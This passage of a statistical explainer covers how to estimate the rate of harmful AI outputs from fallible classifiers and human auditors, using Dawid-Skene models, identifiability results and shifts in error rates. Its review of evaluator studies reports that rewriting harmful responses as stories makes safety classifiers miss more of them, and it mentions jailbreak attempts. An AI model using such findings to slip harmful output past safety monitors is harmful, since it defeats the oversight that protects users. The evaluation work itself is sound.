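The majority vote makes both classifiers look more accurate than they are, because each rater's own vote helps decide what counts as correct. The first round removes much of this bias, although the auditor's estimated sensitivity initially moves in the wrong direction. The estimated prevalence is 20.5% after the second round and 20.4% after the third, and it slowly approaches 20% in later rounds of the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

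Weighing the labels matters more when harm is rare. Suppose three independent raters, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, label the million responses of the running example. A majority vote would count about 1,270 responses as harmful, although only 1,000 are. Exactly two raters flag about 540 responses, of which only 243, or 45%, are harmful. With the right error rates, the model gives each of these responses a 45% probability of being harmful, while the majority vote counts them all as harmful.

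### Starting values and swapped labels

Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop short of the highest likelihood. In an extreme case, the starting values assume that each rater flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. Every output then gets the same q, the next count returns equal rates again, and the estimates never move. The algorithm can also get stuck in less obvious ways, so analysts often run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

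Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, compute a starting point for EM instead of guessing it. They divide the raters into three groups, measure how often pairs and triples of groups give each combination of labels, and solve for the groups' average confusion matrices. They prove that even one round of EM from this starting point reaches nearly the best possible accuracy, given enough raters and outputs, and groups that are right more often than they make any particular mistake. But their version of EM treats all classes as equally common, so it would greatly overestimate the probability of harm when harm is rare. In the running example with three raters, it would give each of the about 29,400 outputs with a single flag a 48% probability of being harmful, when the true probability is 0.09%. A developer who uses the method has to put θ back into step 2.

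Even the highest point of the likelihood is not unique, because "harmful" and "harmless" are only names for the two hidden groups. Replacing θ by 1 − θ and exchanging every rater's s and f swaps the two terms in the bracket, which leaves their sum unchanged. In the running example, a prevalence of 0.1% and classifiers with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% fit the data exactly as well as a prevalence of 99.9% and classifiers with a sensitivity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 90%. The likelihood cannot rule out the second version, so analysts usually assume that the raters are better than chance, meaning that Youden's J (sensitivity minus false-positive rate) is positive. Starting the fit from the majority vote normally leads to the first version. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, choose whichever version agrees better with the majority.

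The assumption that J is positive can be false. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had language models judge whether answers were correct. In seven of their 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, J was zero or negative, and a statistical model restricted to positive J then ranked correct answers below incorrect ones more often than not. All seven used the harder test set and a prompt that withheld the reference answer. In principle, a few trustworthy labels are enough to show which hidden group is which.

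Apart from label swapping, the data determine a single answer only if there are enough raters (see the next section). Two are too few without outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to only two language-model classifiers, but started the algorithm from 400 human labels and used a prior that favoured correct labels. In such a design, the estimates depend largely on the human labels and the prior, so the 400 labels need to be accurate.

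### Human auditors as raters who read only a sample

The auditor in the worked example read all 1,000 outputs, but nobody could read a million. The model also works when the auditor reads only some of the outputs. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* explains that the product for each item includes only the labels that exist. For an output that no auditor read, the product includes only the classifier labels, and step 3 estimates the auditor's error rates from the outputs they did read.

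Including auditors as raters also removes the need to assume they make no mistakes. In the worked example, treating the auditor's labels as the truth would put classifier A's sensitivity at 76% instead of 90%, and its false-positive rate at 29% instead of 25%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to undo this distortion if the auditor's error rates are known and the two raters err independently. Let x be the share of outputs that are harmful and flagged by A, and y the share that are harmless and flagged by A. The auditor confirms A's flag on 14.5% of outputs and rejects it on 23.5%, so

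0.75x + 0.05y = 14.5%

0.25x + 0.95y = 23.5%

The solution is x = 18% and y = 20%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the auditor's count of 19% gives a prevalence of 20%. Classifier A's sensitivity is then 18/20 = 90%, and its false-positive rate is 20/80 = 25%, which matches its true value. The Dawid-Skene model gives the same answer without using the auditor's error rates as inputs, but it needs classifier B.

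Auditors rarely read a random sample of responses. They mostly read those a classifier has flagged, which distorts error rates calculated from the responses they read. Suppose for now that staff in the running example make no mistakes, and that they read half of the flagged responses and one in a thousand of the rest. They read 5,445 flagged responses, 450 of them harmful, and about 989 unflagged ones, almost certainly all harmless. Among the responses they read, the classifier has a sensitivity of about 100% and a false-positive rate of 83%, compared with true values of 90% and 1% across all responses.

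The full likelihood avoids this distortion if the unread outputs stay in the data with their classifier labels. The probability that staff read an output depends only on its flag, so it multiplies the output's contribution to the likelihood by a factor that contains neither θ nor any error rate, and this doesn't change which values maximise the likelihood. Statisticians call labels *missing at random* when they are absent for recorded reasons. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, on breast cancer diagnosis, relies on the same argument, because doctors used recorded patient data to decide whose tissue to examine. The argument fails if auditors choose outputs for unrecorded reasons, such as a hunch about a customer.

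Someone also needs to read some of the unflagged outputs. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* warns that if nobody checks the patients who test negative on both tests, the tests' sensitivities and false-positive rates cannot be estimated. The Dawid-Skene model would still produce figures, because it assumes conditional independence. Suppose that two classifiers, each with a sensitivity of 90%, both catch 810 of 1,000 harmful responses, and each catches another 90 alone. The model would infer that both missed 90 × 90 / 810 = 10. Nobody has read those ten, and the number would be wrong if the classifiers tended to miss the same responses.

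Tuberculosis screening closely resembles a fallible audit of selected outputs. In one screening study, *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, some participants had no bacteriological test, and the tests were imperfect. One approach in the study counted a person as ill if either of two bacteriological tests was positive, and treated that result as perfect. The other, a Bayesian relative of the Dawid-Skene model, allowed for errors in every test. The "either" rule would be a poor choice for rare harm, because two independent auditors who each wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs would together flag almost 2% of them.

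### Using prior knowledge of the error rates

The EM estimates are often exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin and colleagues note of the 1979 results. If an auditor raises no false alarms in a small sample, the estimated false-positive rate can be zero. The model then assigns a probability of 1 that any output the auditor flags is harmful, regardless of the other raters' labels.

Bayesian versions prevent this by starting with a prior for the error rates and updating it with the data. The usual prior, a Dirichlet distribution, works roughly like extra observations. The default in Pullin and colleagues' software is similar to having already seen eight outputs of each true state, with 60% of them labelled correctly. The software then draws many sets of values from the updated distribution to get an interval for each rate instead of a single number. On the anaesthetists' data, the single best-fitting values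 were closer to 0 and 1 and made the results look too certain.

Default priors that suit data on anaesthetists can distort the estimates when harm is rare. Suppose that a classifier raises 20 false alarms in 2,000 harmless outputs, a rate of 1.0%. The default prior adds 8 imaginary harmless outputs, with 3.2 false alarms among them, which raises the estimated rate to 23.2 / 2,008, or 1.16%. That is higher than the running example's overall flag rate of 1.089%, so the corrected prevalence would be negative. The default prior for prevalence adds three imaginary harmful outputs, while a sample of 2,000 would contain about two real ones. With a million labelled outputs, neither prior would matter much.

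The better option is to give each rater a prior based on what is already known about its error rates, which the software allows. A developer whose calibration set contains 20 false alarms in 2,000 harmless outputs and 90 detections in 100 harmful ones can enter those counts directly. Shen and colleagues suggest, as future work, carrying a judge's error rates over from a task with many human labels to one with few. A prior is a natural way to do that, but it should be wide enough to allow for differences between the tasks, or the old rates will outweigh the new data.

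### Panels of language-model judges

Researchers now apply the Dawid-Skene model to panels of language-model judges, with mixed results. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) tested how well the model combines five judges' grades on small data sets. The test material was 1,600 news summaries, 360 dialogue responses and 19,725 translated segments, all with human ratings. Ahn's alternative, also called AGORA, places every item on a single scale of quality and describes each judge by how closely its grades follow that scale and by its cutoffs between grades. With five grades and five judges, this takes 25 parameters, compared with 125 cells in the Dawid-Skene confusion matrices.

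On the full sets, the rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.556 for AGORA and 0.555 for Dawid-Skene, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only 50 summaries, it was 0.550 for AGORA, 0.529 for Dawid-Skene and 0.526 for a plain average of the judges' grades. At that size, 86% of the cells in the confusion matrices had fewer than five observations. Part of the gap between AGORA and Dawid-Skene arises because Dawid-Skene does not account for a 4 being closer to a 5 than to a 1, which would not matter for a harmful-or-harmless label. Ahn tested how well the methods rank items, not how well they estimate prevalence.

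Observations are also scarce when estimating harm, but here the reason is that harmful outputs are rare. With two labels, each rater's table of error rates has only four cells. But if 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of those, a developer needs 50,000 outputs to expect five harmful ones that the classifier missed.

Ba and colleagues tested whether the Dawid-Skene model can identify individual verdicts that are likely to be wrong. They used five benchmarks with panels of 5 to 17 judges and measured doubt by how close the model's probability was to 50%. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority disagreed with the human preference in 34% of cases. The error rate was 22% among the half of cases that Dawid-Skene rated least doubtful. It was 25% when they measured doubt by how evenly the votes split, and 20% with their own method. Their method also uses each judge's stated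 probabilities and its response to changes such as swapping the order of the answers.

Part of that difference arises because the model gives every output in a row of the worked table the same q, so it cannot distinguish a mistaken unanimous verdict from a correct one. Among cases with identical votes, Ba and colleagues found that their method ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one 69% of the time, while Dawid-Skene did no better than chance.

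Asking one language model the same question several times costs less than assembling a panel, so Zhang and Martinez tested whether repeated answers can replace separate raters. They collected 52,500 judgements from seven models, with ten answers per item under each of three prompts. The standard approach counts the positive answers for each item and assumes that the answers are independent given the item's true label. In all 42 settings, its 95% interval for the false-positive rate excluded the value computed from human labels, and it underestimated the sum of the two error rates, typically by 31 percentage points.

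This happens because a language model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it every time. On the test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, most items got ten identical answers, and ten answers carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. A method that assumes the answers are independent treats this agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation between answers to the same item. With this parameter, the intervals for the false-positive rate on the balanced test set contained the human-based value in 90% of settings, but they were about twelve times as wide as before. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate of 25%, the new model still underestimated that rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 22 for the standard model. Correlations this high can occur in practice, since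 those measured on the balanced set ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

Human labels helped more. When a judge barely distinguished correct from incorrect answers (J of about 0.16), revealing the true state of five to seven items cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 29 percentage points to 3. A random sample would achieve less, because the team chose these items to match the whole set's mix of correct and incorrect answers. The labels did not help classify the remaining items, since a label on one item adds nothing to the weak evidence about another.

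## When do the data determine the error rates?

The Dawid-Skene model can estimate prevalence and error rates from almost any table of labels, even one that very different values would explain equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. Identification is separate from sampling error because it concerns what one could recover if one knew that distribution exactly (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009, *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*). If two different prevalences predict the same distribution of labels, a developer can't tell them apart by having the same raters label more outputs.

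### Counting frequencies and unknowns

A quick check is to compare the number of free frequencies in the data with the number of unknowns. Two raters who each flag or pass an output can produce four combinations of labels. The shares of these combinations add up to one, so only three are free. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. In general, R raters give 2^R − 1 free frequencies for 2R + 1 unknowns.

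| Raters | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

With two raters, the range of possible answers can be enormous. Suppose that two classifiers, each with the running example's error rates, label the million responses and err independently. Both flag about 910 responses, and each flags about 9,980 more on its own. All of the following values predict exactly those numbers:

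| Prevalence | Sensitivity of each | False-positive rate of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 100% | 1.01% |
| 0.10% (true) | 90% | 1.00% |
| 0.50% | 41% | 0.89% |
| 13% | 8% | 0% |

Every prevalence between 0.08% and 13% fits too. A developer who ran EM on these labels would get one of these answers, depending on the starting values.

More categories increase the shortfall. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* used two language models to sort code comments into six types of task, which gives 35 free frequencies to estimate 65 unknowns.

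Having at least as many free frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer, though many people think it does, according to Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*. They credit the statistician Leo Goodman with showing otherwise in 1974. Goodman's counterexample, which Allman and colleagues describe, has four raters giving yes-or-no labels and three hidden groups, which for AI outputs might be harmless, borderline and harmful. There are 15 free frequencies and 14 unknowns (two group shares and twelve flag rates), but changing the unknowns can move the frequencies in only 13 independent directions. The unknowns can therefore change together without changing any of the frequencies, so infinitely many solutions fit.

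### Solving for three raters

With three raters and two hidden groups, there are as many equations as unknowns, and the equations have an explicit solution. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) derived it for classifiers in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, and Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) give a compact version for language-model judges in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*.

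Let X_j be 1 if rater j flags an output and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. As before, p_j is the rater's flag rate and J_j is its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. The rater's label differs from its average partly because of the output's true state and partly because of error:

X_j − p_j = J_j(Y − θ) + ε_j

The error ε_j averages zero among harmful outputs and also among harmless ones. Now multiply the deviations of two raters and average over all outputs, which gives their covariance. Conditional independence makes every term that contains an ε average zero, so only the true state contributes:

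c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂

and likewise for c₁₃ and c₂₃. Multiplying the deviations of all three raters gives the third central moment:

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

The three flag rates, the three covariances and T contain the same information as the seven free frequencies. To solve for θ, divide so that the J's cancel:

r = T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)]

Write v for θ(1 − θ). Since (1 − 2θ)² = 1 − 4v, this is r = (1 − 4v)/v, and so

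v = 1/(r + 4)

θ = [1 − √(1 − 4v)] / 2 if T is positive, with a plus sign before the root if T is negative

J₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / (v × c₂₃), and similarly for J₂ and J₃

f_j = p_j − θJ_j and s_j = f_j + J_j

The 1,000 invented outputs from the worked EM example make a good test. Classifier A flagged 38% of them, classifier B 24% and the auditor 19%.

| Pair | Both flag | Product of flag rates | Covariance |
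|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16.4% | 9.12% | 0.0728 |
| A and auditor | 14.5% | 7.22% | 0.0728 |
| B and auditor | 12.4% | 4.56% | 0.0784 |

All three flagged 10.9%. The third moment is that share, minus each rater's flag rate times the share that the other two both flag, plus twice the product of the three flag rates:

T = 0.109 − 0.38 × 0.124 − 0.24 × 0.145 − 0.19 × 0.164 + 2 × 0.38 × 0.24 × 0.19 = 0.030576

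This gives r = 2.25, v = 1/6.25 = 0.16 and θ = (1 − 0.6)/2 = 20%. J is 0.65 for A and 0.70 for both B and the auditor. Classifier A's false-positive rate is 0.38 − 0.2 × 0.65 = 25%, and its sensitivity is 90%. These values are correct, and EM was still approaching them after three rounds.

This solution requires conditional independence, because otherwise the raters' shared mistakes would enter the covariances as if they were evidence of harm. Every rater must also be informative. If the auditor's J were zero, both covariances involving the auditor would be zero, and so would T. Then r would be zero divided by zero, and the developer would in effect have only two raters again. Finally, the prevalence must lie strictly between 0 and 1, because traffic without any harmful output, for example, contains no evidence about sensitivity.

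The last condition has to rule out the solution with swapped labels, which gives the same covariances and the same T. Jaffe and colleagues do this by assuming that more than half of the classifiers are better than chance. For live traffic, a developer can more easily assume that less than half of all output is harmful. With θ below one half, a positive T means the product of the three J's is positive. If the covariances are also positive, the J's all have the same sign, so all three must be positive.

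### More categories and more raters

Allman and colleagues build on a more general theorem for three raters, which the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. Put each rater's label probabilities in a matrix with one row for each true state. The matrix's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If there are r true states and all of them occur, the prevalences and confusion matrices are identified, apart from label swapping, whenever

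I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

With harmful and harmless as the only states, the right side of Kruskal's condition is 6. Each rater's matrix has two rows, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2, and all three matrices must have rank 2 to reach 6. The rows are (s, 1 − s) and (f, 1 − f), which are linearly independent exactly when s differs from f. Kruskal's condition therefore holds exactly when every rater is informative, which matches the algebra above.

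For the three categories harmless, phishing and fraud, the right side is 8. Three raters who can each distinguish all three categories have Kruskal ranks that sum to 9, so one of them could be replaced by a weaker rater. That could be an auditor who only marks outputs as harmful or harmless, provided that the auditor flags harmless, phishing and fraudulent outputs at three different rates. If the auditor caught phishing and fraud equally often, two of the auditor's rows would be identical, the auditor's Kruskal rank would fall to 1, and the sum would be only 7. The labels would still determine the total share of harmful output, but not how it divides between phishing and fraud.

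Allman and colleagues show that if every rater only flags or passes, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 raters are enough for the data to determine the error rates with r states, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three raters for two states and five for three or four. A fifth rater would therefore have been enough to determine the error rates in Goodman's example.

This result holds *generically*, which means that it can fail for some parameter values, but those values take up no volume in the space of all possible ones. Allman and colleagues conclude that analysts are unlikely to run into them. That is reasonable for the exceptions themselves, but it doesn't cover values close to them, such as a prevalence of 0.1%, which is very close to zero.

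### Two raters and two sources of traffic

A developer with only two classifiers could also look for a second body of traffic. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two raters suffice if they label two populations that differ in prevalence and each rater has the same error rates in both. Each population supplies three free frequencies, for a total of six, which equals the number of unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates).

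Classifier A's flag rates in the two populations differ by (θ₁ − θ₂)J_A, so if the prevalences are equal, the second table just repeats the first. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) warn in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that the method can perform very poorly even when the prevalences are merely similar. If the error rates can also differ between populations, each new population adds three frequencies but five unknowns, so adding populations never helps.

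Hui and Walter's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The tests were given to 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%, and such a wide gap helps the method. It estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infected people and the Tine test missed 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test missed 3.3%.

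That agreement is encouraging, but the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second population, so the comparison can't show whether the tests were equally accurate in the school district. Hui and Walter also thought conditional independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the bases of two skin tests are hardly unrelated.

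For AI traffic, the two populations might be consumer accounts and API customers, with the same two classifiers running on both. Nobody would have to read any of the traffic to estimate the error rates. But the method assumes that each classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in both populations, which is a strong assumption. A source with more cyberattacks, for example, may also have more security engineers whose harmless questions cause false alarms. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a medical test's accuracy depends on the population being tested, and the same is true of classifiers.

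Suppose that 0.1% of responses to consumer accounts are harmful and 0.5% of responses to API customers. Both classifiers have a sensitivity of 90% everywhere, but their false-positive rate is 1.0% for consumer accounts and 1.2% for API customers. With unlimited data, the Hui-Walter method would return the following:

| | True value | Hui-Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, consumer accounts | 0.10% | 0.24% |
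| Prevalence, API customers | 0.50% | 1.21% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 58% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% and 1.2% | 0.95% |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate more than doubles both estimated prevalences. The wrong values reproduce all six frequencies exactly, so the developer could not detect the error from the data. If the false-positive rate for API customers were 0.8% instead, solving the equations would give a sensitivity of about 200%, which is impossible, so the developer would know that an assumption had failed.

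In *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study of tuberculosis testing in cattle, Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018) relax the assumption that error rates are equal across groups. Because a vaccine could change how the tests react, they let the tests' error rates differ between vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. They then need animals of both kinds from a high-prevalence population and a low-prevalence one. These four groups give 12 frequencies for 12 unknowns. A developer could similarly separate conversations about computer security from the rest, and find one source with a high rate of harm and one with a low rate for each. The error rates could then vary by subject, but within a subject they would still have to be equal across the two sources.

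Sample size would be another obstacle. Rydevik and colleagues simulated trials with 10,000 to 100,000 animals and concluded that useful precision requires a very large sample when specificity is near perfect. The unvaccinated animals in those simulations had prevalences of 5% and 20%, at least fifty times the prevalence in the running example. The researchers propose first testing a small number of animals of known status and using the results as a prior for the larger study.

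### Rare harm and weak identification

Three independent, informative raters do identify a prevalence of 0.1%, but the evidence can be very faint. Suppose that three raters each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The covariance between any two of them is

0.001 × 0.999 × 0.89² ≈ 0.0008

If all three read the same 1,000 outputs, the standard error of that covariance is about 0.0009, which is larger than the covariance itself. Statisticians call this *weak identification*, which means the solution is unique in principle but can't be estimated precisely from a sample of realistic size.

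A sample of 1,000 outputs contains one harmful output on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. In about 28% of samples, no output gets more than one flag. If each rater has flagged at least one output in such a sample, all three covariances are negative and the equations have no solution.

When all three raters label n outputs, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is approximately 0.039/√n for large n. For 1,000 outputs that is 0.12 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence. Reaching 0.02 points, the target used earlier for the label budget, takes about 38,000 outputs. A rater who never made mistakes would need about 25,000. With raters as good as these three, most of the outputs are needed because harm is rare, and not knowing the true labels adds only about half as many again.

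With weaker raters, which have a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the same target takes about 1.1 million outputs. Two such raters flag the same harmless output by coincidence fairly often, which makes the agreement that comes from real harm harder to detect.

Sensitivity is hard to estimate for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues, whose method finds starting values for EM, also proved that the squared error in a rater's estimated confusion matrix, for a given true state, falls roughly in proportion to 1/(πwn), and that no method can guarantee a faster rate. Here n is the number of outputs, w is the share of them in that state, and π is the probability that the rater labels any given output, so πwn is the expected number of outputs in that state that the rater labels.

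An auditor who reads a random 1,000 of the million responses would see about 999 harmless outputs and 1 harmful one (the values of πwn for the two classes). The audit could give a fair estimate of the auditor's false-positive rate but almost no information about the auditor's sensitivity. Running the two classifiers on the other 999,000 responses would let us estimate the covariance between them precisely, but would add no information about either classifier's covariance with the auditor.

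Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for the starting values is even less useful here. It requires a number of outputs that grows with 1/(w²σ¹³), where w is now the share of the rarest state and σ measures how much the groups of raters agree beyond chance. With one rater in each group, σ is about 0.0008 in the running example, so the guarantee requires more than 10⁴⁰ outputs, ignoring constants. They note that this condition could probably be improved, and it reflects the proof more than the method. On five real data sets, starting EM from a majority vote gave error rates within about one percentage point of those from their starting values. The theorem is therefore no reason to trust or reject the method, and none of these results show that it is safe to use for rare harm.

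If all three raters are classifiers, the developer can overcome the shortage of data by running them on every response. With a million responses, the standard error of the prevalence falls to 0.004 percentage points, so the developer would estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within about a twelfth of its value, with 95% confidence and without human labels. This is far more precise than any human label budget considered so far would allow, but it depends entirely on conditional independence.

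With three raters, we can't test the assumption that their errors are independent. The model has seven unknowns and the data have seven free frequencies, so the fitted model normally reproduces the data exactly whether or not the assumption holds. The only sign of a problem would be an impossible estimate, such as a negative prevalence or a sensitivity above 100%.

A fourth rater leaves 15 − 9 = 6 frequencies for checking. For example, since each covariance is θ(1 − θ) times two J's, independent errors imply that

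c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

and a developer can compare the three products. A mismatch would show that something is wrong with the model. A match would be weaker evidence in its favour: when Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of them with related errors, in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, standard checks of overall fit missed the problem in 26% to 36% of data sets.

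## What happens when the error rate depends on what the output says?

The methods so far use one sensitivity and one false-positive rate for each classifier. But some texts are harder to judge than others, so the false-positive rate is an average over the harmless outputs in the traffic, and the sensitivity is an average over the harmful ones. If the mix of outputs changes, both averages can change, even if the classifier stays the same.

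### Evidence from tests against human labels

The cleanest evidence comes from *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025), an experiment that changed only the style of the text. A language model rewrote 100 model responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. A person who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed what was harmful. When the responses were rewritten as stories, a classifier from the test suite HarmBench missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. The miss rate rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer harmful responses, but its false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four classifiers. The exact sizes of these changes are rough, because there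 were only 50 harmful responses and even the largest increase was 12 responses.

Error rates also vary by subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) labelled 600 jailbreak attempts, which try to get AI models to give help they would normally refuse. The automated evaluator missed 33% of the successful attempts in biology but 11% in cybersecurity. It wrongly counted 7.6% of the failed attempts in chemistry as successes, and none of the 92 in cybersecurity. These rates come from small samples (the 7.6% is 5 out of 66). The team chose most of the sample to balance the evaluator's positive and negative verdicts, which distorts the absolute rates in the same way as an audit that mostly covers flagged responses. The gap between biology and cybersecurity is still wider than chance would usually produce, although it is the widest among the ten possible pairs of subjects.

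For a harm rate of 0.1%, the most important errors are false alarms on *look-alike outputs*, which are harmless but share the surface features of harmful ones, such as advice on defending a network. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that words such as "bomb" or "Nazi party" in historical or medical text can set off filters, even though the filters are large models that do more than match keywords. Most of the false alarms concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content, but these counts partly reflect how many harmless texts of each kind the test contained.

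*Escaping Alignment* (2026) gives rates for a single judge, Granite Guardian, on 12 million responses from a small Qwen model to harmful requests. A statistical fit to all the responses put the judge's false-positive rate at about 0.3%. On the 20 prompts that were hardest to jailbreak, the judge flagged about 1.4% of the responses, and almost all of those flags were false. For a larger Qwen model, the fitted false-positive rate was only about 0.01%. The two fitted rates are statistical estimates, not counts of errors, but the thirtyfold difference between models from the same family suggests that an error rate estimated on one may not hold for the other.

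*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with people's labels on 6,642 responses from four models. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B. For estimating prevalence, this variation between models matters more than the low average. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals, so the paper's conclusion that judges do little better than a coin flip is too strong as a general statement.

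In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), two people checked 400 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The flags were right for 59% of ordinary positives and 54% of borderline ones, where the judge had flagged only one of many responses in the same test run. Chance alone could produce a gap of about that size. Both figures are also precisions, which depend on how common harmful responses are, so they aren't direct evidence of different error rates.

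Errors can also be uneven because the judge applies a different standard of harm from the written policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as judges. The models could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing standard of harm. If a developer's policy permits something that the judge classifies as unsafe, the false alarms will be concentrated in that content.

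The error rate may also depend on length. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three language-model judges that decide whether a web agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in a browser, has succeeded. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the transcripts, but 18% to 48% in the third that were long or had reached a length cap. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun this older analysis, which concerns success at tasks, not harm. Long transcripts may also come from harder tasks, so length may not be the cause.

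Error rates don't always change with content, however. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) scored the same evaluators on two human-labelled collections, one of which excludes refusals and so contains more ambiguous responses. On that collection, StrongREJECT had higher accuracy (93.0% instead of 89.5%) but a lower F1 score (85.0% instead of 89.8%). A sensitivity of about 86% and a false-positive rate of about 6% on both collections would nearly reproduce all four figures if about a quarter of the responses were harmful in the more ambiguous collection and about half in the other. The scores may therefore differ mainly because harmful responses were rarer in the more ambiguous collection, with little change in the error rates.

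### How a change in harmless text looks like a rise in harm

Suppose that the classifier in the running example wrongly flags 0.2% of ordinary harmless text and 20% of look-alikes. When the developer assembles the calibration set, look-alikes make up 4% of harmless responses, and the false-positive rate is

0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 20% = 0.992%

or about 1%, as before. Then a security firm signs up, and the share of look-alikes rises to 6%. The number of harmful responses stays at 1,000, and the classifier still catches 900 of them.

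| | Look-alikes at 4% | Look-alikes at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged harmful responses | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged look-alikes | 7,992 | 11,988 |
| Flagged ordinary responses | 1,918 | 1,878 |
| Flag rate | 1.081% | 1.477% |
| Actual false-positive rate | 0.992% | 1.388% |
| Prevalence, corrected with 0.992% | 0.10% | 0.54% |
| True prevalence | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction subtracts only the old false-positive rate, so the estimate counts the extra false alarms as harmful output. The developer would conclude that harmful output had risen more than fivefold. The confidence interval does not reflect this bias, because it covers only sampling error. More labels of the old kind would only narrow the interval around 0.54%.

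Each additional percentage point of look-alikes raises the estimate by 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the true prevalence. If look-alikes fell to 3%, the estimate would be −0.12%.

Sometimes the safety measure that the developer wants to evaluate changes the mix of outputs. Suppose an update trains the model to answer dangerous requests with safe general information instead of a flat refusal. Harmful responses fall by half, to 0.05%, but look-alikes rise from 4% to 4.5% because the new answers discuss dangerous subjects. The corrected estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.16%, so the update would appear to have increased harm.

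### The size of the bias

Ameur and colleagues derive an exact formula for this error. They assume that the classifier treats the same text in the same way wherever it comes from, so that only the mix of texts can differ. Write s₀ and f₀ for the average sensitivity and false-positive rate on the calibration set, and s* and f* for the averages on the live traffic. The live flag rate is

p = θs* + (1 − θ)f*

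but the developer computes (p − f₀) / (s₀ − f₀). Subtracting the true θ leaves the bias that remains however much data there is:

B = [ θ(s* − s₀) + (1 − θ)(f* − f₀) ] / (s₀ − f₀)

With the numbers above, the sensitivity doesn't change, so the first term is zero. The second term is 0.999 × 0.396%, and dividing it by 0.89 gives 0.44 percentage points. Adding that to the true rate of 0.10% gives an estimate of 0.54%.

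A change in sensitivity matters far less here than a change in the false-positive rate, as with errors in measuring the two rates. If live harmful outputs were harder to recognise and sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the bias would be −0.045 percentage points and the estimate would be 0.055%. That bias is serious, but it is proportional to the true rate.

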